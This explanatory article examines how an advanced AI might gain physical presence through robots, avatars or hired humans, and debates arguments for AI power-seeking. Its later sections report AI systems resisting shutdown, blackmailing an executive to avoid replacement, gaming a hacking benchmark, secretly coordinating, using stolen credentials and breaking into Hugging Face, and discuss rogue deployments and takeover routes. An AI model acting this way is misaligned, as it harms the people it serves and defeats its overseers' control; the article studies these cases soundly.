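# How and why an advanced AI system might acquire a physical presence through robots, avatars or human proxies

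## What physical presence means for a computer program

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, and the most advanced ones run on servers in data centers, often far from the people who use them. Physical presence for such a program means being able to sense things, change things or be perceived at a place in the physical world. The program can gain this only through a machine it controls, an image of a face or body that people respond to, or a person who carries out its requests.

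For decades, the physical presence of computer programs was mostly a topic for robotics. The topic has widened because language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, now operate other software, which can give them access to money, machines and people.

### What a program can do from a data center

By itself, a language model takes in text or images and puts out text. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a robot. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for picking the next action.

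*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model; the "harness", the surrounding software that manages memory, tools and permissions; the environment where actions take effect; and the user or institution that gives the agent authority. The agent's intelligence comes mainly from the model, but what it can affect depends heavily on the other three parts. For example, even a weak model can empty an account if it has broad credentials, whereas a much better model without tools can only describe how to do it.

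*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives some idea of what people attach to agents, based on 177,436 tools that developers published for them between November 2024 and February 2026. Perception tools fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Action tools include those for logging in to accounts, sending email, running code, transferring cryptocurrency, placing phone calls and moving a robotic arm. Over the sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads.

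Downloads are a rough proxy for use, since they count installations, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download figures. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the rise mostly reflects agents that edit files and click through web pages and is weak evidence about agents that move objects.

Agents can also pay for things. Visa, which has a commercial interest because it sells payment services, reports that x402, an open protocol for payments by software, handled about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026. Those totals give an average of roughly 14 cents, although Visa's own article puts it at a fraction of a cent. Such payments typically buy a data query or computing time. Larger purchases, such as flights, look much like ordinary online shopping. An agent that reorders stock for a shop already has some physical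 effect, because warehouse workers and drivers respond to the order.

An actuator is anything that turns a signal into physical change, such as a motor, a valve or a robot arm. The definitions that the US standards agency NIST has collected do not restrict what sends the signal, which can be a fixed circuit, software or a person. An AI agent can therefore open the same valve that a thermostat does, provided that someone has connected the agent to it.

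Making that connection used to take specialists weeks or months for each laboratory or factory. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which is meant to cut the work to hours or minutes. Each device gets a driver, software that translates between the computer and the machine, with plain commands such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. The device's owner adds notes on facts that cannot be learned from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this information to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

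In one of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera where the beam had moved, and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command. At QuEra, a maker of quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that recovers a laser's exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. These results come from Anthropic and its partners, and Zhu and Cai point out that no independent program has checked them. They also point out that a common driver does not give a model any understanding of how fluids behave or arms collide.

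### Where that stops

The same laboratories also show the limits. The standard works only with devices that have a programming interface. Protein samples at the drug company Genentech foamed and caused errors, and Anthropic reports that researchers had to guide Claude to see that the fault was physical and not a software bug. The remedy was also physical. An agent connected to a fixed instrument can do only what that instrument does, where it stands. If a sample plate slides off the bench, the agent needs a person or a robot arm that can reach the floor to pick it up.

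Most agents work through screens. *VisionClaw* (2026), a paper on agents in smart glasses, observes that they lack direct awareness of the user's surroundings. An agent can book a table at a restaurant with no way of noticing that the restaurant has closed down and its door is boarded up.

Physical actions also can't generally be undone. A programmer can restore a damaged file from a copy, but Zhu and Cai note that there is no general equivalent for things that are spilled, worn or broken. Reliability therefore matters more. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p* to the power *k*. With a 90% success rate, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 35%. That may be tolerable for drafting a spreadsheet, which the agent can redo, but it is a poor record for carrying glassware, which can break.

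### Four abilities in one word

Talk of an AI "having a body" runs together four abilities that can come apart.

Sensing a place means getting current information from it. A security camera lets a program sense a place but do nothing else there. Mobility lets a program sense many more places. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) contrast software that can watch only from fixed points with robots that carry their sensors into rooms where nobody had installed a camera.

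A program is perceived at a place when people there can see or hear it as something in front of them. People in a lobby can perceive a program that appears as a face on a screen, even if the program has no camera to see them with.

To move things, a program needs an actuator in the right place with enough strength and control, but it doesn't need a face. For example, a motorised lock on a warehouse door is enough to let someone in or keep them out.

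Maintaining one's own hardware means keeping the servers, power supply and cooling working, and eventually replacing them. People rarely think of this when they picture an AI with a body, but the other three abilities depend on it. Unlike an animal, a program can move to another machine before the old one fails, if someone copies it there or it has the access to copy itself. It therefore doesn't depend on any particular server, but it still needs one to run on, and at present human technicians maintain them.

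The routes to physical presence differ in which of these abilities they supply. An avatar is a visible body or face for a program, shown on a screen, in a headset or as a projection. It cannot push or lift anything. A robot is a machine with sensors and actuators. Fixed equipment, such as that used in laboratories, is included here, although it cannot move around. A human proxy is a person who carries out a physical or social act at the direction of an AI system, knowingly or not. For example, a florist who delivers flowers ordered by an agent may never learn that no human placed the order.

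| Route | Sensing a place | Being perceived there | Moving things there | Maintaining its own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar | Only if the display has a camera or microphone | Yes, wherever there is a display | No | No |
| Robot | Yes, and a mobile one can go and look | Yes, as a machine | Yes, within its reach, strength and skill | Only if robots can repair servers, and each other |
| Human proxy | Yes, through the person's reports and photographs | Indirectly: others meet the person, not the program | Yes, over the range of what people can do | Yes, if the person has the skill and access |

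The table lists what each route could supply at its best, not how well current robots perform. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes robots as getting better at crossing cluttered rooms and handling everyday objects.

### One errand by each route

An AI agent might have to collect a parcel from a post office counter. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* quotes an early listing that asked for someone to "pick up a registered package from the USPS [US Postal Service] office downtown".

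An AI agent asked to collect a parcel can do much of the errand with software alone. It can read the delivery notice in its user's email, look up the opening hours and phone the office. It can also try to avoid the trip by requesting redelivery through a web form, so that the carrier's own staff bring the parcel to the door. If the carrier refuses, a person or robot has to go to the counter.

An avatar could appear at the post office on a tablet that somebody brought or on a suitable screen already there. It could greet the clerk, explain whose parcel it is, display the tracking number and, with a camera, check the label. A persuasive face might even get the clerk to hold the parcel for another day. But the avatar can't lift the parcel, so somebody still has to collect it.

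A robot could in principle do the whole trip. Perlo and colleagues list package delivery among the existing uses of AI-driven machines, but collecting a package from a counter built for people is harder than delivering one. The robot has to get through the door, wait in a queue, explain why it is there, grip a box of unknown weight and size, and bring it back undamaged, all without anyone resetting it along the way. According to *Physical AI* (2026), robotics research has long concentrated on parts of such a task, like a single grasp or a short stretch of terrain. For a registered item, the clerk will also normally want identification and a signature, a difficulty that better motors would not remove. A robot has no identity document, so someone with the authority to do so has to decide that it may sign.

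An AI agent might use a human proxy because a person can walk into a place and ask for something. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the strong claim that an agent that hires people gains all the physical capabilities a person has, including driving cars, moving objects and dealing with others face to face. The hiring steps on the site RentAHuman are simple enough for a program to follow. The agent sets the task, the place and the proof required, then picks a person nearby. That person does the job and sends evidence, and the agent approves the payment, which the site has held in the meantime. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) likens such sites to services that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, except that they sell physical action.

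"Gains all the physical capabilities" overstates what the agent gets, which is a person who has agreed to try. The proxy may misread the instructions, refuse at the door, keep the parcel or send a photograph of a different one, and the agent can judge the result only from the evidence it receives. The proxy also needs the addressee's authority to collect the parcel, as the robot did. Someone must also take the job and finish it. Wilkins reported in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*, for the technology site Futurism, that the San Francisco listing offered $40 and drew 30 applications, but nobody had completed it two days later. This illustrates that finding applicants does not guarantee a completed errand, but a single case on a site a few days old proves little about hiring proxies in general, and neither news report establishes whether a program or a person wrote the request.

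If the parcel holds a replacement power supply for the server on which the agent runs, collecting it is only a small part of the job. Someone still has to enter a locked building, find the right rack, take out the failed part and fit the new one. An avatar could at most talk a technician through the repair. A robot would have to be built for that kind of work, and would soon need spare parts itself. A hired stranger who could collect the parcel from the post office would not get past the data center's front desk. The operator's own technicians can do the repair, but they would do it for their employer whether or not the agent asked.

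### Why a program might come to have such means

An instrumental goal is something a system wants because it helps with almost any further aim. Examples include money, continued operation and control of equipment. A system "wants" something in this sense if it reliably picks actions that bring it about, whether or not it has feelings. In the parcel errand, the box is the aim and the $40 is instrumental, since money would have helped with nearly any other errand too.

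Some writers hold that a sufficiently capable AI would seek physical means itself, as an instrumental goal. Others expect people to supply bodies unasked because robots and avatars are useful and sell. A third view is that an AI only needs to direct people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* reports a warning from AI safety activists that a disembodied agent could threaten humanity's existence by paying humans to work for it. Others disagree with all these views and expect AI to remain dependent on human labour, whatever agents can buy or operate in the meantime. They consider a self-sufficient AI, one whose machines could maintain and expand themselves with no human work, a distant prospect.

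## The view that an AI would seek physical means for its own ends

The idea that an AI would seek machines of its own comes from a general argument about planning. A system that chooses actions for their effects has reason to pursue instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and controlling equipment, because they would help it achieve almost any final goal.

### The argument and its premises

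The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented an early version of this view. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he used "drive" to mean a tendency that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on that paper, discusses the example of a robot built only to play chess.

Omohundro's example is a chess robot that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He argues that a system able to rewrite itself would remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because they waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling and never be better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without such inconsistencies behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the action with the highest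 average utility, weighted by probability. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so actions that lead to shutdown score very low. Acquiring space, time, energy and matter scores well because they would help it play more chess. Omohundro concluded that, without very careful design, the robot would resist shutdown, copy itself to other machines and steal resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If so, nobody can assume that a very intelligent system would care about people or have modest wants. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these raise the chance of success for a wide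 range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can pursue an aim without one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other plans.

Seeking technology and resources involves the physical world, since both make it easier to build things. Bostrom suggests that an AI could use extra matter and energy for faster computers, backup systems and defences. Even a system whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to check the count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything else it valued. But he notes that software able to copy itself need not care much about any particular machine. On this argument, an AI would therefore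 be interested in servers, power and the means to maintain them, and in a humanoid body only if it helped with those.

Bostrom himself limits the claim, saying that agents without an easy way to gather resources and turn them into something useful may often find that doing so isn't worth the effort. He adds that rivals with similar powers complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands.

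Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity, give a more recent account of how a digital system could reach the physical world. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (2025), part of the online material for their book, they say that an AI could pay, blackmail, trick or ask people to help it. It could also take over robots by hacking them or deceiving their owners, and companies might hand it fleets of robots anyway. They add that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and no robots.

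Most of this concerns what an AI could do, and the case that it would want to has to come from the earlier argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's best real example is the protest by users when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, though they acknowledge that the model was not trying to recruit supporters. The episode is evidence that people will take a model's side, which would be useful to a system that sought help, but not that any system seeks it.

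### What must hold before a system seeks power

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the argument into a list of conditions that people can check separately. He writes mainly about an AI that tries to take over the world, but says the same conditions apply to milder acts, such as interfering with shutdown or gathering resources. Taking control of a warehouse full of robots would be one such act.

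Some of the conditions concern planning. The system must be able to search through plans and carry one out, and its behaviour in the case at hand must result from that planning. A language model might be able to draft a good plan to acquire servers even though its ordinary replies come from no such process. The system must also stick to the plan, since it won't complete it if it switches to a conflicting priority the next day. Finally, its search must include the plan. Someone sent out for coffee doesn't normally consider seizing power to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea if it came up.

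The system also needs suitable motives. It must care at least partly about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period to gain the new power and use it. A robot that takes a week to obtain is no help to a system that must deliver coffee in five minutes.

Even then, the attempt has to look better than the alternatives. Carlsmith names five things that decide this:

- how satisfied the system would be with its best harmless option;
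- how much it would value the result of a successful attempt;
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or stealing;
- how likely it thinks success is;
- how much it would dislike the result of a failed attempt.

Carlsmith's main point is that the classic argument assumes a system powerful enough to succeed easily and by many routes. Such a system can mostly ignore the risk of failure, and if it objects to one route it can take another. For a weaker system, all five considerations matter, and the answer depends on details the general argument leaves out.

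### A toy choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system's only goal requires hardware to run for ten years. If it leaves the hardware to people, the chance of reaching ten years is 0.6. If it acquires machines of its own, the chance is 0.9. But if people catch it in the attempt and shut it down, the chance is zero. The attempt therefore improves the system's chances only if the probability of being caught is below one third.

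If *r* is the risk that people catch the system, the attempt gives it an overall chance of 0.9 × (1 − *r*). At a 20% risk the chance is 0.72, which is better than the 0.6 from leaving things as they are, but at a 40% risk it falls to 0.54. The two options are equal at a risk of one third.

That threshold depends on how good the harmless option is. If there is a 0.8 chance that people would keep the hardware running, the attempt is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 11%. On this reasoning, an operator can weaken the motive by watching more closely or by making it more likely that the system will keep running. An objection to stealing also weakens the motive. If the system counts theft as a loss of 0.15, the value of an attempt with a 20% risk drops from 0.72 to 0.57, and the attempt is no longer worthwhile.

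The figure of 0.9 depends on the big assumption that the system's own machines would get power, spare parts and repairs for ten years without the operators it had just escaped. A system that still relied on human technicians might gain very little from the attempt.

### Objections and replies

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes the most detailed case against the argument. He points out that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him carry out his plans, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. The same reasoning applies to the toy choice. Having its own machines would always raise the system's chances from 0.6 to 0.9, but it has no reason to pursue them if doing so carries a 40% risk.

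Some defenders reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the system's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out.

Gallow then works out what a rational agent would choose if its desires were unknown. A desire function *D* gives each way the world could turn out, *W*, a number for how well that outcome would satisfy the agent. Gallow treats these numbers as random and independent, with the same average for every *W* and an even spread on both sides of that average. The agent values an act *A* at the sum of *D(W)* × *P(W)* over every *W*, where *P(W)* is the probability of *W* if the agent does *A*. For any two acts, random desires are then as likely to favour one as the other. An agent choosing only between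 taking some robots and leaving them alone would be equally likely to do either.

With three or more options, the odds can become uneven. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the value of an act has standard deviation σ × √(Σ*P(W)*²). The square root is 1 for an act certain to lead to one world, and 0.5 for an act equally likely to lead to any of four. The value of the predictable act therefore varies twice as much, so it is more often the best option and also more often the worst. Gallow concludes that there is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, resources or technology as such, and notes that keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending it.

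The obvious reply is that nobody will pick an AI's goals at random. As Carlsmith points out, developers want systems that can run a company or make money over a year. Money and equipment help with such goals. Gallow accepts that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets the matter aside.

But if training can produce long-term goals, it might also produce a firm objection to theft. If so, what developers actually train matters much more than what most possible goals would favour. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the comparison that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is a poor reason to expect a particular car not to work. Whether developers can shape motives this reliably is an open empirical question. Gallow's result seriously weakens the claim that almost any AI would want physical resources, but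 it has much less effect on the narrower claim that systems trained to achieve things over long periods would want them.

Others dispute particular steps in the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that a rational agent need not protect its goals, because giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means to it. This conflicts with Gallow's finding of a bias towards keeping one's desires. The case for seeking hardware can still hold without that step, because a system that has a goal today has some reason today to secure the means to it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts are adequate for his argument. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the idea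 that power is a convergent goal.

A more practical objection is that trained assistants may have no lasting goals. A chatbot, for example, answers a question and stops. Gallow asks why software couldn't play chess, manage money and direct air traffic without wanting anything. A system that wanted nothing would have no use for ten more years of hardware.

The usual reply is that companies are building agents for longer and longer tasks, and an agent told to make a profit over the next year effectively has a year-long goal. That is fair, but Carlsmith still considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic argument, because a year-long task doesn't give a system a reason to care about what happens after the year ends. Such a goal could give an agent reason to rent extra servers or hire someone, but not to build a robot workforce that would take five years to complete.

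### What recent systems have done

Shutdown experiments test part of the argument. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then explicitly told models that allowing shutdown took priority over the maths, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tried. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to. Unclear instructions can therefore explain part of the behaviour but probably not all of it. The maths problems also gave the models a reason to keep going that didn't depend on valuing their own existence.

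Anthropic studied goal conflict in the same year. It placed models in a fictional company as email agents and let them discover that the company planned to replace them, in some versions with a system that had a different goal. Models from several developers often blackmailed the executive responsible. Anthropic designed the story to leave them few other ways to prevent the replacement, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. They suggest that current models can plan a harmful act to protect a goal or their own position. None of these experiments gave the models a robot or a way to buy hardware.

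The largest real case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what the agents were trying to do. METR's team read messages and reasoning records during six days at OpenAI's offices.

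The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

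Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took less than four hours to work out how to calculate the flags without solving the exercises. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags. Instead they set out to fool the scorer. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR says the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", more than by stealing answers.

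The incident supports one part of the classic argument quite well. While pursuing their goal, agents took things that are useful for many goals. They used other people's login details, gained administrator access to the package store, and ran code on a rented computer that belonged to another company's customer. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most of those active on the board joined in. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) classes such behaviour as "overreach", which includes acquiring or using resources an agent was not meant to have.

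The agents' behavior fits a simple survival drive less well. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances, and several crashed or ended their own runs while passing on useful information. For this work, others recruited agents that had little of their computing budget left. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This is closer to Bostrom's suggestion that software might care more about its goal continuing than about any one copy of itself. A plainer explanation is that agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, as METR reports. A researcher also told the team that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

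The agents' behaviour also varied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR relied heavily on other AI agents to sort through the records, and it describes these as often unreliable and perhaps too charitable to the agents they were studying. Its account of the motive is the best available, but METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

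The agents took things only to get a passing score through software, which does not amount to wanting a body. A robot would have been useless for that purpose, and a longer-lasting supply of hardware would have helped only until they submitted their answers. Their not seeking physical means is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do if such means were useful to it.

A system could take a step towards independence without a robot by secretly running copies of itself on computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a rogue deployment. After examining agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it withstand serious efforts to stop it. This is a judgement about what could happen. Even a successful rogue deployment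 would run on machines that people own and maintain.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI system that tried, unprompted, to obtain a robot, buy hardware for itself or hire someone to look after its servers. Cases in which a user tells an agent to hire people don't count, since the user supplies the motive. This lack of cases is weak evidence against the view, because few agents have had both a long-term goal and a realistic way to get such things.

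### What would settle the point

A useful experiment would give agents many unrelated long-term goals and access to money, robots and people for hire, without ever suggesting that they use them. Physical means would help with the goal in only some runs. The experimenters could also vary how reliably people maintained the agent's hardware and how likely they were to catch it taking more, as in the toy choice. If agents with very different goals kept trying to secure hardware, did so more when people were less reliable, and held back as the risk of being caught rose, that would be strong evidence for the instrumental argument. If they sought equipment only when the task plainly called for it, and gave it up when the task ended, they would look more like the agents in the Hugging Face case.

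The experiment would have to account for agents that suspect they are being tested. The ExploitGym agents spent days trying to satisfy a scorer that didn't exist, and an agent that expected a scorer to reward restraint might show restraint for that reason alone. Records from real use would therefore matter as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst of them and how training produced those motives. The most informative record would be of an agent that kept paying for servers, or hiring people to maintain them, after it had finished its task and had no instruction to continue.

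## The view that people will give AI systems bodies unasked

People have already put AI models in control of robots. Companies built these robots because they expected customers to pay for them. On this view, the motive for giving AI a physical presence comes from the people who build, buy and live with robots, so even a system with no lasting goals could end up running a warehouse.

### Robots as an investment

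Investors are putting a lot of money into general-purpose robots, whose software is meant to handle many different tasks. Minfin's *Конец шоу с гуманоидами* (2026), a column on a Ukrainian finance site, cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that such robotics attracted about $21 billion in the first eight months of 2026, against about $9 billion in all of 2025. That is about three and a half times the 2025 monthly rate. McKinsey's earlier article *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?* reported that annual funding had only passed $1 billion by 2024.

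Other counts differ because they include different things. Hannover Messe's *Robotics Is Rolling in Money* (2026) gives a figure of $55.8 billion by early June 2026 from the data company Dealroom, which defines robotics more broadly. Arab News' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves* reports 93.5 billion yuan ($13 billion) for Chinese companies in embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or another machine) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. These totals probably overlap, so they can't be added together.

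Governments are also backing embodied AI. China has named it a national priority, which McKinsey links to a $138 billion innovation fund, though that figure is the size of the whole fund, not the amount spent on robots. The European Investment Bank, owned by the EU's member states, invested alongside Amazon and Nvidia in a funding round of up to $1.4 billion for the German company NEURA Robotics.

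Much of the new money is for software. The Chinese robot maker Unitree planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan by selling shares. It set aside 2.02 billion for AI models and 1.11 billion for robot bodies, according to Global Times' *Consumer-oriented embodied AI model developer secures 500 million yuan funding in China*. A consultant quoted by Arab News says competition has pushed down hardware prices, so robot makers expect their profits to come from "the brain".

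The commercial case for humanoid robots depends on one machine being able to do many jobs. Figure, an American company, wants to sell one robot for millions of tasks. Tesla's chief executive has said that its robot Optimus could generate $30 trillion in revenue. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), quotes both companies and explains that a robot that worked like a person could take over a job without the employer having to reorganise the workplace. Such a robot would also need software that can cope with almost any task. Companies seeking profit therefore have a strong reason to combine a general model with a general body, which is also what an AI with aims of its own would find most useful.

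Although investment is strong evidence of what people want, it is weak evidence that they will get it. Minfin's columnist thinks funding has outpaced sales, and notes that the best model in one simulated test completed only about 13% of its tasks. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes for the same investors, which may bias him, but he also gives technical reasons. If he is right, many of these bodies will never reach customers, and companies seeking profit will mainly build specialised machines.

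### Whether a mind needs a body

People might also build bodies for AI because they believe intelligence requires a body. In that case, a company that wanted a more capable AI would need to give it a body even if nobody wanted to buy robots.

The idea is as old as AI research. In *The Case For Embodied Intelligence*, Brooks traces the distinction between embodied and disembodied intelligence to a 1948 paper by Alan Turing. Turing thought that a sure way to make an intelligent machine would be to replace every part of a person with machinery and let the result roam the countryside, but he considered this too hard with the technology of the day.

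Brooks became the best-known defender of the embodied approach through papers he wrote at MIT in the 1980s and early 1990s. He argued, among other things, that simplified worlds hide the difficult parts of a problem. Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, could plan a route and push large painted blocks around, but only in bare, carefully lit rooms. It would have failed in an ordinary office. Brooks's own robots kept checking their sensors instead of relying on a complete internal map.

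Brooks also argued that sensing and acting give a program's words something to refer to. Without some contact with the world, he held, a program can only link words to other words, such as "cup" to "drink" and "drink" to "liquid".

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to those papers, argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposed that researchers study agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier. Most of today's AI agents work on files and web pages, which is close to what the paper proposed.

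In *Why AI needs a physical body to reach its potential* (2020), the computer scientist Mark Lee argues more narrowly that social understanding requires a body. In his example, Sally says, "I think that John likes Zoe but thinks that Zoe finds him unsuitable". To follow her, a listener has to keep track of what Sally thinks, what John thinks, and what John thinks Zoe thinks. Lee says this requires a sense of self, which requires a body with a viewpoint, a place in space and a set of familiar actions. He adds that a designer can't write a sense of self into a machine, because the result would be the designer's own viewpoint, so the machine would have to learn it as an infant does.

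The writer Kevin Kelly considers a weaker version in The Technium's *The Need For a Body*, in which a body might be needed to create a mind but not to run it. An AI could use a body to learn about concepts such as cause and effect, then pass that learning on to minds without bodies. But Kelly doubts that a mind would do well without a body for long, and he expects AIs that work closely with people to have one.

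Language models are the main evidence against the strong version of the claim. Brooks now accepts that they became fluent and able to answer general questions without any of the experience of the world that researchers had expected them to need. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of physical AI, say the models can also help to plan a robot's actions.

Lee's claim has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies, yet they tried to anticipate how a scorer would judge them. Lee could reply that the agents had no real viewpoint or sense of self, which the episode doesn't refute. But he also said that AI would need bodies for proper social interaction, and many people already greatly value their long conversations with chatbots.

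The claim is much stronger for space and touch. Alt and colleagues say that models trained on text, or even on images, still lack spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects move, fall and collide. Supporters of the embodiment hypothesis expect a system to learn these abilities, among others, more efficiently by acting in the world.

Brooks makes the most detailed argument about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes a filmed experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. She could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles, so the difference came from the loss of feeling in her fingertips.

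Brooks argues that machine learning worked so well for speech, images and text because engineers could build on ways of recording and transmitting them that people had developed long before, such as telephony, photography and writing. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. Figure and Tesla hope to teach their robots mainly from video of people at work, which doesn't record what they felt. Brooks prefers experiments like one at MIT, in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand with touch sensors, so researchers can record movement and contact together.

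This supports something like Kelly's scaffolding. Collecting the data may require a body, but a model can learn from the data without having been in that body. Alt and colleagues describe π0.5, a robot model that can work in kitchens and bedrooms it hasn't encountered before. Its training data included recordings from several robots and images from the web.

The strong claim that intelligence needs a body therefore looks wrong, though skilled handling of objects quite plausibly does require data from bodies. Companies therefore have a good reason to build robots for physical work, but little reason to build one for a system that writes reports. This could change if physical training improved other abilities. Alt and colleagues think it might, possibly by a lot, and say they would reconsider if a model learned strong physical skills from text alone. This is still a hypothesis, but a company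 that believed it would have a reason to put its best model in a robot.

### Robots as company

Some people want a machine to keep them company. Sony sold a robot dog called Aibo long before language models existed. More recently, the Japanese company Groove X designed Lovot, a wheeled robot that responds to hugs but does no housework. Intuition Robotics built ElliQ, a talking tabletop device with a moving head, for older people who live alone.

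An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post argues that robots with expressive faces will win trust and empathy, and so sell better. A face may not be necessary. In the World Economic Forum's *3 shifts shaping how we engage with intelligent systems* (2026), a technologist describes getting industrial robots, of the kind that weld car frames, to notice people and follow their gestures. She writes that a robot "only comes to life when someone is there to meet it".

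These are the views of enthusiasts, and the wish for company doesn't always lead to a robot. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o were attached to a chatbot without a body. Pepper, a humanoid made to interact with people, sold less well than its maker's smaller robot, according to Brooks. A companion mostly needs to be perceived, for which a voice or an avatar is enough, and it rarely needs physical strength.

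A person who needs help getting out of bed needs a care robot strong enough to lift them. The wish for company and the demand for labour then lead to the same product, used in the home of someone who may depend on it.

### The proposal to refuse

If people are the ones who give AI systems bodies, they could also decide not to. In *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, the designer Christopher Butler (2025) proposes an international treaty against doing so. He starts from *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an arms race ends with machines that no longer need people and exterminate them. Butler thinks this outcome depends on robots, because a superintelligent AI without them would still need human help, whereas one with them could copy itself and spread in ways nobody could stop.

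Butler's treaty would forbid AI to have robot bodies or to operate aircraft, ships and road vehicles. It would also keep AI out of power grids, water systems, weapons and nuclear facilities. The ban includes fixed machines, such as those on car assembly lines, unless humans fully control them. In effect, he wants to keep AI away from most powerful actuators, whatever they look like. He agrees that profit is the driving force, so he doesn't expect companies to stop on their own.

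Alt and colleagues take the opposite view, that robots are too useful to forgo. They think physical AI could make houses, medicines and food much cheaper, take over dangerous jobs, and help elderly and disabled people live more independently. They also fear robots that build other robots, and armies that no longer need the consent of soldiers. But they want to make the machines safer and use the transition to choose what kinds of machines people will live with.

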